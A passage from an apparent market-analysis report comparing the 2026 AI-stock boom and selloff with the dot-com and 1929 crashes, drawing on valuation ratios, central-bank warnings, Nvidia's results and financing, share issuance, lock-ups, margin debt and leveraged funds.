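The comparison is rough because an earnings yield isn't a promised return. Companies reinvest part of their earnings, and if the reinvestment goes well, profits grow faster than inflation, which a bond's payments cannot do. Shares also compare better with bonds on the forward ratio than on CAPE. A forward ratio of 22 is an earnings yield of 4.5%, which is 1.6 points more than the real bond yield of October 2026. In March 2000 the earnings yield was only 4.0% even on the forward ratio, slightly less than inflation-protected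 bonds paid.

So the argument that shares offered too little in 2026 depends on doubting the profit forecasts. In 2000, even an investor who accepted analysts' profit forecasts for the coming year could do about as well in bonds.

### CAPE and returns over the next ten years

*Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook* (Campbell and Shiller, 1998) tested whether expensive markets later did worse. It used US data going back to the nineteenth century to compare the ratio at the start of each ten-year period with the change in inflation-adjusted share prices over that period. High ratios tended to come before poor decades. The ratio explained roughly a third of the variation in ten-year price changes, which is a lot for a single measure but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

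They also looked at how high ratios came back down. If investors paid high prices because they correctly foresaw fast growth in profits, earnings should have caught up with prices. Historically, ratios had come down more through falling or stagnant prices than through earnings growth.

The peaks in the table fit this pattern. Inflation-adjusted prices fell by about 50% in the ten years after September 1929 and by about 37% in the ten years after March 2000. They rose by about 41% in the ten years after October 2007, when CAPE was the lowest of the three. These figures leave out dividends. Three handpicked peaks also aren't enough to prove the pattern.

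A simple sum shows how a high ratio can hurt returns. Price equals CAPE times average earnings, so if average earnings grow by 4% a year after inflation while CAPE falls from 40 to 20 over a decade, the yearly change in real prices is

1.04 × (20 ÷ 40)^(1/10) − 1 = −3%

If CAPE stays at 40, prices rise by 4% a year instead. The calculation doesn't show whether or when the ratio will fall. It could halve in one year or gradually over ten, so CAPE is of little use for predicting the next twelve months.

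The late 1990s are the standard example. CAPE passed its September 1929 level in the summer of 1997, and the S&P 500 then rose by more than half before it peaked in March 2000. Campbell and Shiller had concluded from the prices of early 1997 that real share prices would probably fall substantially over the next ten years, but by January 2007 real prices had risen by about 46%. Anyone who sold in 1997 could have bought back at a lower price in early 2009, twelve years later.

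Official warnings have also been poorly timed. An Irish Times article about the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, is headlined *The ECB has been warning about expensive stocks since 2014* (2026). The S&P 500 almost quadrupled between the end of 2014 and 6 October 2026.

### Objections to CAPE

Some economists think CAPE exaggerates how expensive modern markets are. Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2016 that changes in accounting had made reported profits hard to compare over time. Newer rules required companies to record a loss on many kinds of assets when they fell in value, but usually did not let companies record a gain until they sold the assets. Recessions therefore cut reported profits more than they once did, and the huge losses of 2008 and 2009 raised CAPE for the next ten years.

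Siegel's argument was stronger in 2016 than in 2026, because those losses have since dropped out of the ten-year average. The average still includes the pandemic year of 2020, but profits fell less then, and for a much shorter time.

Large US companies now keep more of each dollar of sales as profit than they did for most of the twentieth century, partly because technology companies make up more of the index and partly because the government cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2018. An average that still includes 2017 understates what companies can earn if profit margins stay high, but it may be a better guide to future profits than the latest year if competition or the cost of data centers pushes margins down.

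The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks because many of the cases count the same episode again, as with the "Hidden Bear" signal. Monthly data from 1881 to 1997 contain well over a thousand ten-year periods, but two that start a month apart share 119 of their 120 months. Only eleven fit without overlapping, so one unusual decade can change the result a good deal.

CAPE has also averaged more than 25 since 1990, compared with about 15 before, and it fell below 15 only briefly, in early 2009. An investor who waited for CAPE to return to its pre-1990 average before buying would have stayed out of the market for almost all of three decades. These objections weaken any claim that CAPE must fall back to 15, but they give less reason to expect a ratio of 40 to last, since that is very high even by the standards of recent decades.

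### What the IMF, the Bank of England and the ECB said

In autumn 2026 all three institutions warned about the prices of AI shares, but they had made their most direct comparisons with the dot-com peak a year earlier.

The IMF published its *Global Financial Stability Report* on 13 October 2026, a week after the record close. In a summary for the IMF's blog, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) wrote that the companies driving the boom had exceptional earnings growth. They warned that weaker AI investment or profits could set off a correction, and that higher bond yields could also lower the value of AI assets. They compared bond yields with the past, writing that yields might be moving back toward their levels in the years before the 2008 crisis. The report also found that the core AI companies' profits had so far eased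 the pressure on valuations, according to *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

The IMF had been blunter in October 2025, when it called valuations "stretched" and said that concentration in the US market had passed its dot-com level, as The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) reported. The fund added that a narrow group of very large companies was driving the newer rally, whereas dot-com speculation had spread across hundreds of technology stocks. The S&P 500 gained nearly 18% between that warning and its record a year later. On 20 November 2026, after the correction, it was still about 4% above its level on the day of the warning.

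The Bank of England made the closest comparison with an earlier peak. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, had used the earnings yield implied by CAPE. The committee found the US yield near its low and, on some measures, considered valuations "comparable to the peak of the dot com bubble" (quoted by Edison Group). That December, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) described US share valuations as close to their most stretched since that bubble.

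By July 2026 the Bank of England's view had become more mixed. Its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributed part of the rise in share prices to good earnings news, but found that valuations had become more stretched on some measures. Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published after the correction, still listed the valuations of risky assets as a vulnerability and described repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn.

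A technology can raise productivity across the economy and still disappoint the shareholders who financed it. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said of the AI boom that "not everybody always wins", in remarks reported by Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, five days before the S&P 500's record. On 9 November he warned that investors might be paying for gains that would come late or not at all, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026).

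The November edition of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also said that valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related firms. It warned that a change in investors' beliefs about AI could cause an abrupt fall, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). According to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026), the review drew parallels with the dot-com bubble and treated a wave of large share offerings as a possible sign that the boom was in a late stage.

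Five ECB economists went further in a blog post giving their own views. They thought a correction was likely and put euro-area households' exposure to US technology companies at about €440 billion, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *ECB*. Politis' *ECB Economists Say AI Stock Market Correction Is Likely* reported that European shares were cheaper and less dominated by technology, but that they tend to fall when American ones do. The economists also thought that governments and central banks had less room to respond than after the dot-com collapse.

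### Was it a bubble?

People who called the market a bubble in October 2026, such as the investors whose warnings Rao reported the morning after the record, could cite a CAPE that had been higher only in the dot-com years. They could also point out that bonds offered a real yield at least as high as the earnings yield on shares, with much less risk. They could be right even if AI succeeded, as long as profits grew more slowly than investors had priced in.

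Defenders of the prices could point to forward ratios, which compare share prices with expected earnings. The Bank of England's study of AI shares acknowledged that the usual measures left out the high earnings growth that analysts projected for many of these companies. The AI leaders of 2026 were also already earning enormous profits, and their shares cost about half as much relative to expected earnings as those of the leaders of 2000. But this defense depends on forecasts made during a boom, when AI companies' spending adds to one another's profits.

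Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor at the University of Chicago, took a position between the two. In January 2026 he told Fortune that there was no AI bubble. By 18 November, with the selloff well under way, he put the chance that the US market was already in a bubble at 70%. He also said that the market "might be overvalued, but it is not absurdly overvalued".

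The two statements are compatible because Lamont uses four signs to identify a bubble, and high prices are only one of them. The others are widespread belief in a bubble, new money flowing into the market, and companies selling more shares than they buy back. The last sign had been missing in January. Lamont thought the case based on prices alone had grown stronger, mainly because real interest rates had risen, but still did not consider it "a slam dunk".

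In October 2026 CAPE was near its 2000 level, but shares were less expensive relative to bonds. The earnings yield on shares (the inverse of CAPE) was about 0.4 percentage points below the yield on inflation-protected bonds, compared with 1.9 points below in March 2000. A half-point fall in real bond yields would have closed the 2026 gap. Closing the 2000 gap through share prices alone would have required a fall of about 45%, taking CAPE from 43 to 24.

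## Where did the comparison with the dot-com crash hold, and where did it fail?

By 20 November 2026, several large hardware companies had lost about as much of their share price as they lost in 2000, and suppliers were again financing their customers. Companies had also begun to sell more shares than they bought back, as in 1999 and 2000. But the leading companies of 2026 earned far more than those of 2000, customers were using the equipment they had bought, and the Nasdaq Composite had fallen only about a third as far as it had by the end of 2000.

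### Technology and everything else

In early October, Michael Hartnett, chief investment strategist at Bank of America, compared the 2000 and 2026 markets by sector. In the six months before March 2000, technology shares rose more than 40%, while every sector except technology and telecommunications fell. Consumer staples, such as food and household goods, fell 30%. Hartnett saw the same division in 2026, according to 卜's article *美银Hartnett：2000年3月“科网泡沫”峰值前6个月* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

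Hartnett's account of 2000 fits the main indexes. In the six months to 10 March 2000, the Nasdaq Composite rose about 75%, while the Dow, which held few technology companies, fell 10%. Procter & Gamble, which makes detergent and diapers, lost about 30% of its value in one day that week after warning of disappointing profits.

The split between technology and the rest of the market was newer and shallower in 2026 than in 2000. Technology was the only sector to rise in September, but the equal-weighted S&P 500 had set a record as late as 14 August. The Wall Street Journal article *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026) reports that health care gained 24% between late April and 20 November. On 6 November, consumer staples were less than 3% below their recent high, by Carlson's figures. If they had lost 30% by early October, they would have needed to rise almost 40% in a month to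 reach that level.

Technology shares also moved together less in 2026 than in 2000. Chip stocks peaked on 10 March 2000, the same day as the Nasdaq Composite, but in 2026 they peaked more than three months before the S&P 500.

After the 2026 peak, the market behaved more like it did in 2000. Between the S&P 500's high in 2000 and the end of that December, utilities and consumer staples each rose more than 40% as investors left technology for companies whose sales hold up in bad times. In 2026 investors again moved money into health care and other laggards, but those stocks gained much less.

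### Seven companies in both selloffs

Mackintosh listed seven technology companies whose shares fell in both periods. The figures for 2000 run from each company's high to the end of the year, and those for 2026 run from its high to about 20 November.

| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
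| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average fall was 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026. Mackintosh concluded that a reader could not tell from these numbers alone which year had the burst bubble.

The result depends heavily on the choice of companies. All seven survived the dot-com crash, at least as listed names. The list leaves out WorldCom and Global Crossing, two telecommunications companies that went bankrupt in 2002, and the many internet firms that closed. In November 2026, nobody could know which AI companies would fail.

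The list also leaves out the largest technology companies, which make the two years look less alike. Microsoft's shares lost about 63% during 2000 and Amazon's about 80%. On 25 October 2026, they were 5% and 14% below their highs. The Nasdaq Composite, as a whole index, is a fairer test than seven companies. It was 51% below its record at the end of 2000, and 18% below its 6 October close on 20 November 2026.

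Some of the 2026 falls had company-specific causes. Intel's had much to do with personal computers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, and the Securities and Exchange Commission began examining the company's accounting. *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that the inquiry was at an early stage and could end without charges. Huang was back in the job by 23 November (Estrada, 2026, *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe*), but the accounting questions remained.

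A large fall can also follow an even larger rise. Micron's shares nearly quadrupled in three months before losing more than half their value, according to *WSJ увидела сходство распродаж акций ИИ с крахом доткомов* (2026), the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's summary of Mackintosh's article. They still cost almost twice as much as before the climb. Among the AI companies, CoreWeave came closest to the typical dot-com chart. Its shares more than quadrupled after their 2025 stock market debut, then fell back to the offering price.

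Chip stocks as a group were 36% below their record on 6 November, four and a half months after their peak. At the end of 2000, nine and a half months after the dot-com peak, they were down about 57%, and at the dot-com low of October 2002 they were down about 84%. Kadoa puts the fall at 87% because it measures to the lowest close before the next record, which took almost eighteen years. That close came in November 2008, during the financial crisis.

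The S&P 500's fall in 2026 was similar in size to its first fall in 2000. The index lost 11.6% in just over six weeks in 2026, compared with 11% in the three weeks after its March 2000 peak. By 1 September 2000 it had recovered to within half a percent of its record, but then the long decline began. The partial recovery of late November 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a repeat.

### Profits then and now

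Nvidia was the company at the center of the boom in 2026, as Cisco was in 2000. Nvidia published its latest results on 17 November.

| | Cisco, year to July 2000 | Nvidia, quarter to 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $18.9 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 55% | 103% |
| Net income | $2.7 billion | $65.3 billion |
| Net income as a share of revenue | 14% | 56% |

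Nvidia earned about 24 times as much in three months as Cisco had in a year, while consumer prices roughly doubled between the two periods. Little of Nvidia's profit came from rising share prices; its stakes in other companies added only a net $1.8 billion (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, Fortune). By contrast, Intel made about $3.8 billion on its investments in 2000, a quarter of its pre-tax profit.

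Cisco, Intel and Microsoft were solidly profitable in 2000, but many internet companies were not. Amazon lost $720 million in 1999 on sales of $1.6 billion. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor who tracks new listings, found that only about 14% of the technology companies that went public in 1999 were profitable.

Still, good results didn't protect Cisco. In November 2000, eight months after the Nasdaq peaked, it reported quarterly revenue 66% higher than a year earlier. Two quarters later its revenue fell 30% from the previous quarter, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold parts and equipment. Customers facing long waits had ordered more than they needed, and many orders disappeared once the economy slowed. A shareholder who relied on the November figures would have had very little warning.

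Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, which includes an extra week, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. Its commitments to buy supplies had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than two and a half years of its cost of sales at the profit margin it forecast. The commitments secure parts while demand grows, but they would leave Nvidia badly exposed if its customers cut their orders as Cisco's did.

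Nvidia's customers also differed from Cisco's, many of which were young telecommunications companies that relied on borrowed money. In 2026 the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center products in one quarter, 56% of the total. Their other businesses earned large profits, although Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative.

The remaining $47.5 billion came from smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses. Sales to this group had grown 195% in a year, while sales to hyperscalers grew about 70%. These growth rates imply that customers outside the hyperscalers supplied more than half of the increase in Nvidia's data-center revenue. Nvidia was therefore coming to depend more on these customers, some of which had much less money of their own.

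### Unused fiber and busy data centers

Telecommunications companies of the late 1990s built networks for traffic that did not arrive in time. Executives often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, but Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratories, found that it was doubling about once a year. New equipment also let each fiber carry many more signals, so capacity grew even faster than the length of cable. By common estimates, less than 5% of the long-distance fiber in the United States was in use by 2002. The price of capacity collapsed, and many network owners could not pay their debts.

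AI companies faced shortages in 2026, the opposite of the problem in the dot-com crash. Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business grew 48% in a year, and Lam Research's shares fell because shortages would delay its deliveries. Chip prices were reportedly still rising in early October. The property firm CBRE had found that only 1.6% of data-center space in the main North American markets was vacant in the first half of 2025.

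A full data center can still lose money. Its tenant may be an AI company that pays the rent with investors' cash and will leave when the cash runs out. Shortages are also poor evidence of lasting demand, because they encouraged the excess orders that hurt Cisco.

A glut of chips might also do more lasting damage than a glut of fiber. Fiber can carry traffic for decades, and companies that bought it cheaply after the crash eventually used much of it. The large cloud companies generally expect a server to last five or six years, so chips that stood idle for three years would lose much of their value before demand caught up.

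In its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November, the Federal Reserve judged that the pace of data-center investment could soon exceed that of the 1990s telecommunications boom, according to *美联储重磅报告* (2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. The Fed also noted that strong cash flow had reduced the large cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until 2026.

### Suppliers that financed their customers

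An equipment maker can increase its sales by lending customers the money to buy its products. It counts each sale as revenue immediately, but if the customer fails, the supplier loses both the loan and future orders.

The best-known case of a supplier financing its customers in 2000 was Lucent, which made telephone equipment. It had promised them about $8 billion in financing, equal to nearly a quarter of its annual revenue. One customer, the wireless company Winstar, had a credit line of up to $2 billion from Lucent and went bankrupt in April 2001. Cisco and the Canadian company Nortel also financed customers, on a smaller scale.

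Nvidia mostly bought shares in AI companies. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October 2026, almost twelve times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to Osmonbekov. It also had $32 billion of future commitments to neoclouds, the small companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing power. Its credit guarantees, which are promises to pay if another company cannot, had reached $118 billion, including $105 billion for one data-center project in Ohio.

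Nvidia's neocloud commitments and guarantees add up to $150 billion, about a third of its annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Lucent's promises were a smaller share of its revenue. But Nvidia could cover its total with about seven months of profit, while Lucent would have needed more than six years of profit at its 2000 level. Nvidia's financing was therefore large enough to inflate demand for its chips, but much less likely to ruin the company.

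Buying a customer's shares is also safer than lending to it in one respect, because the customer has nothing to repay and a bad year doesn't force it into default. Nvidia can lose only what it paid for the shares. A guarantee is more like Lucent's loans, because the loss comes when the customer is already in trouble.

The Federal Reserve's report also described how chip makers often guarantee the future value of used chips, which makes lenders more willing to accept the chips as collateral. If many borrowers failed at once, the value of used chips would probably fall just as the guarantees came due. The report warned that companies could be far more exposed to a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggested.

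James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, called Nvidia "double exposed" because weaker AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments. Lucent had also been doubly exposed. Kisner also pointed out that Nvidia had the cash to make the investments and that shareholders had rewarded it for doing so.

### Lamont's four signs of a bubble

Companies issued huge amounts of stock in 1999 and 2000, and Owen Lamont considered such issuance the best evidence of a bubble. His other three signs are high prices, money from new investors, and "bubble beliefs", when unusually many investors think shares are overpriced but will keep rising.

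Share issuance matters because executives know their own companies better than outsiders do. In *The smart money is selling equity*, a November blog post for Acadian Asset Management, Lamont argued that companies tend to buy back shares when the shares are cheap and sell them when they are expensive. The usual measure is net issuance, the value of new shares companies sell minus the value of shares they buy back.

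In January 2026, when companies were not yet issuing much new stock, Lamont told Fortune (2026) that he didn't see "the smart money as acting like there's a bubble". His *Waiting for the IPO wave* had also described the market for initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public, as "comatose".

By November he counted $2.4 trillion of net issuance over twelve months, compared with net buybacks of $69 billion in the previous twelve months. This change was the main reason he put the probability of a bubble at 70%.

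SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, accounted for $2.2 trillion of the $2.4 trillion in net issuance. It raised $75 billion in its June IPO, then the largest in history, but Lamont's method counts the full market value of a newly listed company. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, according to Lichtenberg. Adding only the $75 billion it raised would bring the total to $267 billion.

Lamont's total equals 3.1% of the US market's value, still below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. Counting SpaceX at the amount of money it raised lowers the figure to about 0.35%. Lamont's method is a reasonable measure of how much stock insiders may eventually sell, but it overstates how much they had sold by November.

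Even without SpaceX, companies had changed from net buyers of their own shares to net sellers. The seven largest technology companies, which include Alphabet, Meta and Tesla, bought back a net $144 billion in the year to November 2024 but issued a net $276 billion in the year to November 2026. Net issuance by all companies except SpaceX was $192 billion that year, so the rest of the market must still have bought back about $84 billion more than it sold. In 1999 and 2000, by contrast, hundreds of companies were selling shares.

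Nvidia, the most important AI company, also bought back $61.2 billion of its own shares in nine months. If executives' trades in their companies' shares are a signal, these buybacks were the opposite signal, and Nvidia's shares then fell by almost half.

Lamont did not know whether companies were selling shares because the shares were overpriced or because they needed money for data centers. "Could be both," he told Lichtenberg. Meta planned to raise nearly $98 billion in equity for its AI spending. A company with profitable projects might sell shares at a fair price, so selling shares to fund construction is weaker evidence of a bubble than owners selling shares to cash out, although the telecommunications companies of 1999 also raised money to build.

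### Can new shares bring the market down?

Federal Reserve figures show the same change as Lamont's. US companies outside finance bought back a net $602.9 billion of shares in 2023. In the second quarter of 2026 they issued shares at a net annual rate of $612.8 billion, according to International Business Times' *Could SpaceX And Anthropic's Record IPOs Undermine A Key Pillar* (2026). SpaceX's $75 billion sale raised this figure too, adding about $300 billion because an annual rate multiplies the quarter's total by four.

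The investment firm GMO estimated that the added supply of shares could push US share prices down 15% to 20% over thirty months, depending on how quickly the owners of newly listed companies sold. Unless new money enters the market, investors who buy those shares must sell others to pay for them.

*The hottest debate on Wall Street right now* (Ma, 2026) reported the opposing view in June, that companies issue shares when investors are eager and earnings are strong. Heavy issuance would then be as often a sign of a healthy market as a threat to it. Companies sold $344.7 billion of new stock and convertible bonds in the first half of 2026 and early July, more than in any full year from 2022 to 2025, according to *科技巨头掀起融资狂潮* (金融界, 2026). Despite this supply, the S&P 500 set a record in October.

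The same article gave precedents for both views. Some investors blamed the dot-com crash partly on the share sales of late 1999 and early 2000. But issuance was also very high in 2021, and the S&P 500 rose 27% that year. The index then peaked on the first trading day of 2022. Heavy issuance therefore came shortly before a fall in both cases, but investors could not have used it to predict the month.

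### Lock-ups and the Anthropic offering

When a company goes public, its founders, employees and early investors usually agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling their shares for a set time, often 180 days. This keeps the supply of tradable shares small at first, and the supply can jump when the lock-up ends.

*DotCom Mania* (Ofek and Richardson, 2003) uses lock-ups, which temporarily bar insiders from selling, to explain both the rise and the fall of internet shares. Betting against a share requires borrowing it and selling it, which was difficult and expensive when so few internet shares were available, so optimists set the prices. In late 1999 and the first half of 2000, an unprecedented number of lock-ups expired, and insiders, who were less optimistic than the public, could sell. The paper links the collapse in prices to their sales.

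*The IPO Lock-Up Period* (2000), an earlier paper by the same economists, found that a share's price typically fell 1% to 3% when its lock-up ended, even though investors knew the date in advance. This supports the idea that supply affects prices, but it doesn't prove that lock-ups caused the crash. A wave of IPOs always produces a wave of expiries some months later, and rising interest rates and shrinking cash reserves were also hurting internet companies at the time.

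The mechanism could matter in 2026 because the two largest offerings sold such small parts of the companies. SpaceX raised $75 billion, about 3% of its value. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November. Its shares rose 17% that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That implies a value of about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, so Anthropic sold a little over 5% of its shares. A standard 180-day lock-up would end on 9 December for SpaceX and in May 2027 for Anthropic, although large companies often release shares in stages.

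Anthropic's shares lost about 9% on their second day of trading, when the S&P 500 fell 3.7%. Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"*, noted how closely the plunge followed the offering. But the offering alone can't explain the fall, because the news about Nvidia's accounting came out that same day and $81 billion is only about 0.1% of the value of the US market.

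Terrats (2026) reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Lamont had said before the offering that its success would make him more confident that there was a bubble, as would a wave of about five smaller IPOs a week. By his reasoning, the recovery in Anthropic's shares was a bad sign for the market, because eager buyers encourage other companies to sell shares.

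### Was it 1998 rather than 2000?

Optimists could accept the comparison with the 1990s but argue that the selloff resembled 1998 rather than 2000. The S&P 500 fell 19% in the summer of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, and chip stocks roughly halved between August 1997 and October 1998. Neither fall ended the boom, and the S&P 500 rose about 60% from its August 1998 low to its peak in March 2000.

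Several facts about 2026 fit the earlier date better. Chips were scarce, while the telecommunications glut became obvious only in 2000 and 2001. The leading companies' shares cost less relative to expected profits than the leaders' shares did in 2000. Large companies were selling shares, but Lamont had yet to see the crowd of small offerings that marked 1999. Profits were also growing quickly, whereas total US corporate profits, as measured in the national accounts, stopped growing after 1997 even as share prices kept soaring.

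The comparison with 1998 is weak on interest rates. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate three times in the autumn of 1998, which helped the market recover, whereas in October 2026 investors expected it to raise rates. Shares were also already more expensive, measured by CAPE, than at any time in 1998.

The argument also assumes that booms pass through the same stages, so that an investor can match the current market to a date in the dot-com boom. But a market may peak before it reaches the excesses of 1999. Even if the match to an earlier date were right, an investor who held for the whole cycle could still lose money. Someone who bought the S&P 500 at its low in August 1998 was down 19% in October 2002, before dividends.

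### The recession of 2001

Mackintosh considered the recession that followed the dot-com crash the big difference from 2026, at least so far. That recession spread the damage to companies with little connection to technology and contributed to another deep selloff in 2001. At the end of 2000, the S&P 500 was only about 14% below its record close. Most of its eventual 49% fall came over the next 21 months, as reported earnings per share for the index roughly halved between 2000 and 2001. The collapse of Enron and WorldCom, which had both falsified their accounts, made investors doubt the profits that remained.

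Коммерсантъ reported that the US economy was still holding up in November 2026. Mackintosh saw two ways falling shares could weaken it. AI companies might cut their construction plans, which would hurt equipment makers, energy suppliers and their lenders. Households that had lost money on shares might also spend less.

However, it is too early in the selloff for the absence of a recession to mean much. The US economy was also healthy just after the dot-com peak, with unemployment at 3.8% in April 2000, its lowest in thirty years. The recession began in March 2001, a year after the S&P 500 peaked, and the economists who date US recessions did not announce it until that November. With the same delay, a recession after the October 2026 peak would begin in October 2027.

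## What did 1929 have in common with 2026?

In both years shares were expensive, investors expected a new technology to transform the economy, and they were borrowing much more than before to buy shares. But this borrowing equaled about 10% of the market's value in October 1929 and about 2% in October 2026. In 1929 the United States also lacked deposit insurance and tied its currency to gold. Those two conditions contributed more than the crash did to the 86% loss that followed.

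### Who invoked 1929?

People compared 2026 with 1929 in different ways. Five days after the record close, Mark (2026) likened faith in AI to the technological optimism of the 1920s in an Investment Watch Blog post, *In 1929, investors believed a new industrial age would keep stocks climbing*. Mark also pointed to household debt and asked, "What if the technology revolution is real, but the prices are still wrong?" The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, whose history *1929* appeared in October 2025, was more concerned about borrowed money and the sale of risky investments to the public. Kadoa used the Great Depression only as a benchmark for how far shares can fall.

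Household debt is the weakest of these parallels. The Federal Reserve's November stability report found that household debt was still shrinking relative to the economy and below its historical median, according to Yicai (第一财经). Late payments on car loans were well above normal, but most homeowners had substantial equity in their homes.

Far more Americans own shares now than in 1929. About 1.5 million people, a little over 1% of the population, had accounts with stockbrokers then, and about 600,000 of those accounts were for buying with borrowed money. In 2022, 58% of American families owned shares, mostly through retirement accounts, according to a Federal Reserve survey. A crash would therefore affect far more households than in 1929, but few of them would owe a broker money.

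### Buying on margin

Buying shares on margin means paying part of the price and borrowing the rest from a broker, who keeps the shares as security. If an investor puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of shares, a 10% rise doubles the investor's money. A 10% fall leaves the shares worth $90, all of which the investor owes the broker.

When shares bought with borrowed money drop in price, the broker demands more cash, which is known as a margin call, and sells the shares if the investor can't pay. Those sales push prices down further and can set off margin calls on other investors.

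By the autumn of 1929, the 10% deposit often cited in popular histories was unusual. No federal rule set a minimum, so brokers chose their own, and many raised it to 40% or 50% as they grew nervous. Congress gave the Federal Reserve power over margin loans in 1934, and the minimum deposit for most shares bought on margin has been 50% since 1974. After the purchase, the investor's stake must stay above 25% of the shares' value, and many brokers require more.

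Under the modern rules, an investor who buys $100 of shares with $50 of savings and a $50 loan gets a margin call when the shares fall by a third, to $66.67, because the investor's stake is then $16.67, a quarter of their value. By 20 November 2026 the S&P 500 had fallen much less than that, but Nvidia had lost more than 40% since 6 October. Anyone who had bought Nvidia on 6 October with the largest permitted loan would have had to add cash or sell.

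| | October 1929 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to share buyers | $8.5 billion | $1.448 trillion |
| Growth over the previous year | About 55% | 22% |
| Share of market value | 9.8% | About 1.9% |
| Minimum deposit | Set by each broker, often 40–50% | 50% |

The 1929 figures cover loans to members of the New York Stock Exchange at the start of the month. They leave out money that banks lent directly to investors, so the true total was higher. *Wall Street is loaded up on margin debt* (Mark, 2026) provides the 2026 loan figure, and Lamont's figures on share issuance imply the market value of about $77 trillion. Margin debt would have to be more than $7 trillion to reach its 1929 share of the market.

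Margin debt equaled 6.2% of M2, a measure of the money supply that includes cash and most bank deposits, compared with about 18% in 1929. Mark reproduced a post on X that made the borrowing look more alarming by measuring it against M2 and described the ratio as near historic highs.

### Did margin debt give a warning?

Margin debt grew fast enough in 2026 to justify some of the concern. In August, NPR's *The money investors borrow to trade in the U.S. stock market* (Wong and Mulvey, 2026) reported that margin debt was above $1.5 trillion, 50% higher than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *U.S. Margin Debt Growth Slows to 31.4% but Stays Near Record* (2026) reported that annual growth had reached 53.7% in May, close to the rate before the 1929 crash. A Bank of America analysis found that, since 1998, margin debt had grown faster only in 2000, 2007 and 2021, each time before a market decline.

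These are only three cases. Margin debt also usually grows fast late in a boom, because rising share prices allow investors to borrow more. A low starting point also raised the May figure. FINRA's *Margin Statistics*, the brokerage industry regulator's monthly series, shows that margin debt had dropped to $851 billion in April 2025, during the tariff selloff, and had only partly recovered by May 2025.

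Margin debt peaked in June 2026, about four months before the S&P 500. According to Advisor Perspectives, a financial research site, margin debt peaked in the same month as the market in 2000, three months before it in 2007 and two months before it in 2021. But investors could recognize the June peak only after several lower readings, and FINRA publishes each month's figure about three weeks after the month ends. Advisor Perspectives concluded that there had been too few such episodes to treat margin debt as an early warning of a major selloff.

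By the end of October 2026, margin debt was only about 4% below its peak, so most of the borrowing that supported share prices was still in place when the November falls began. In 1929, by contrast, broker loans fell by more than half between the start of October and the end of the year.

### Leveraged funds, options and hedge funds

Margin debt doesn't include several modern ways to multiply gains and losses. A leveraged exchange-traded fund (ETF) is designed to deliver a multiple of an index's daily return, and an inverse ETF the opposite of that return. According to Mark, who cited the Federal Reserve, the two kinds together held more than $170 billion.

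A fund that promises twice the daily return of an index needs $200 of exposure for every $100 of its investors' money. If the index falls 5%, the exposure shrinks to $190 and the investors' money to $90. The fund now needs only $180 of exposure, so it sells $10. In general,

required trade = *L* × (*L* − 1) × index return × fund assets

where *L* is the promised multiple. The result is also negative for an inverse fund in a falling market, since −1 × −2 = 2, so both kinds of fund sell when prices drop and buy when they rise.

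If all $170 billion were in double-leveraged or simple inverse funds, a 5% fall would produce about $17 billion of selling. That is tiny compared with the whole market, but much of it would come near the end of the trading day and in a few popular stocks. Triple-leveraged funds trade three times as much as these funds for each dollar of assets. On 5 November, when chip stocks fell more than 11%, a triple-leveraged chip fund would have lost about a third of its value and sold shares worth two-thirds of its value that morning.

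An investor in such a fund can't lose more than the purchase price and never gets a margin call. Instead, the fund itself has to sell every time prices fall.

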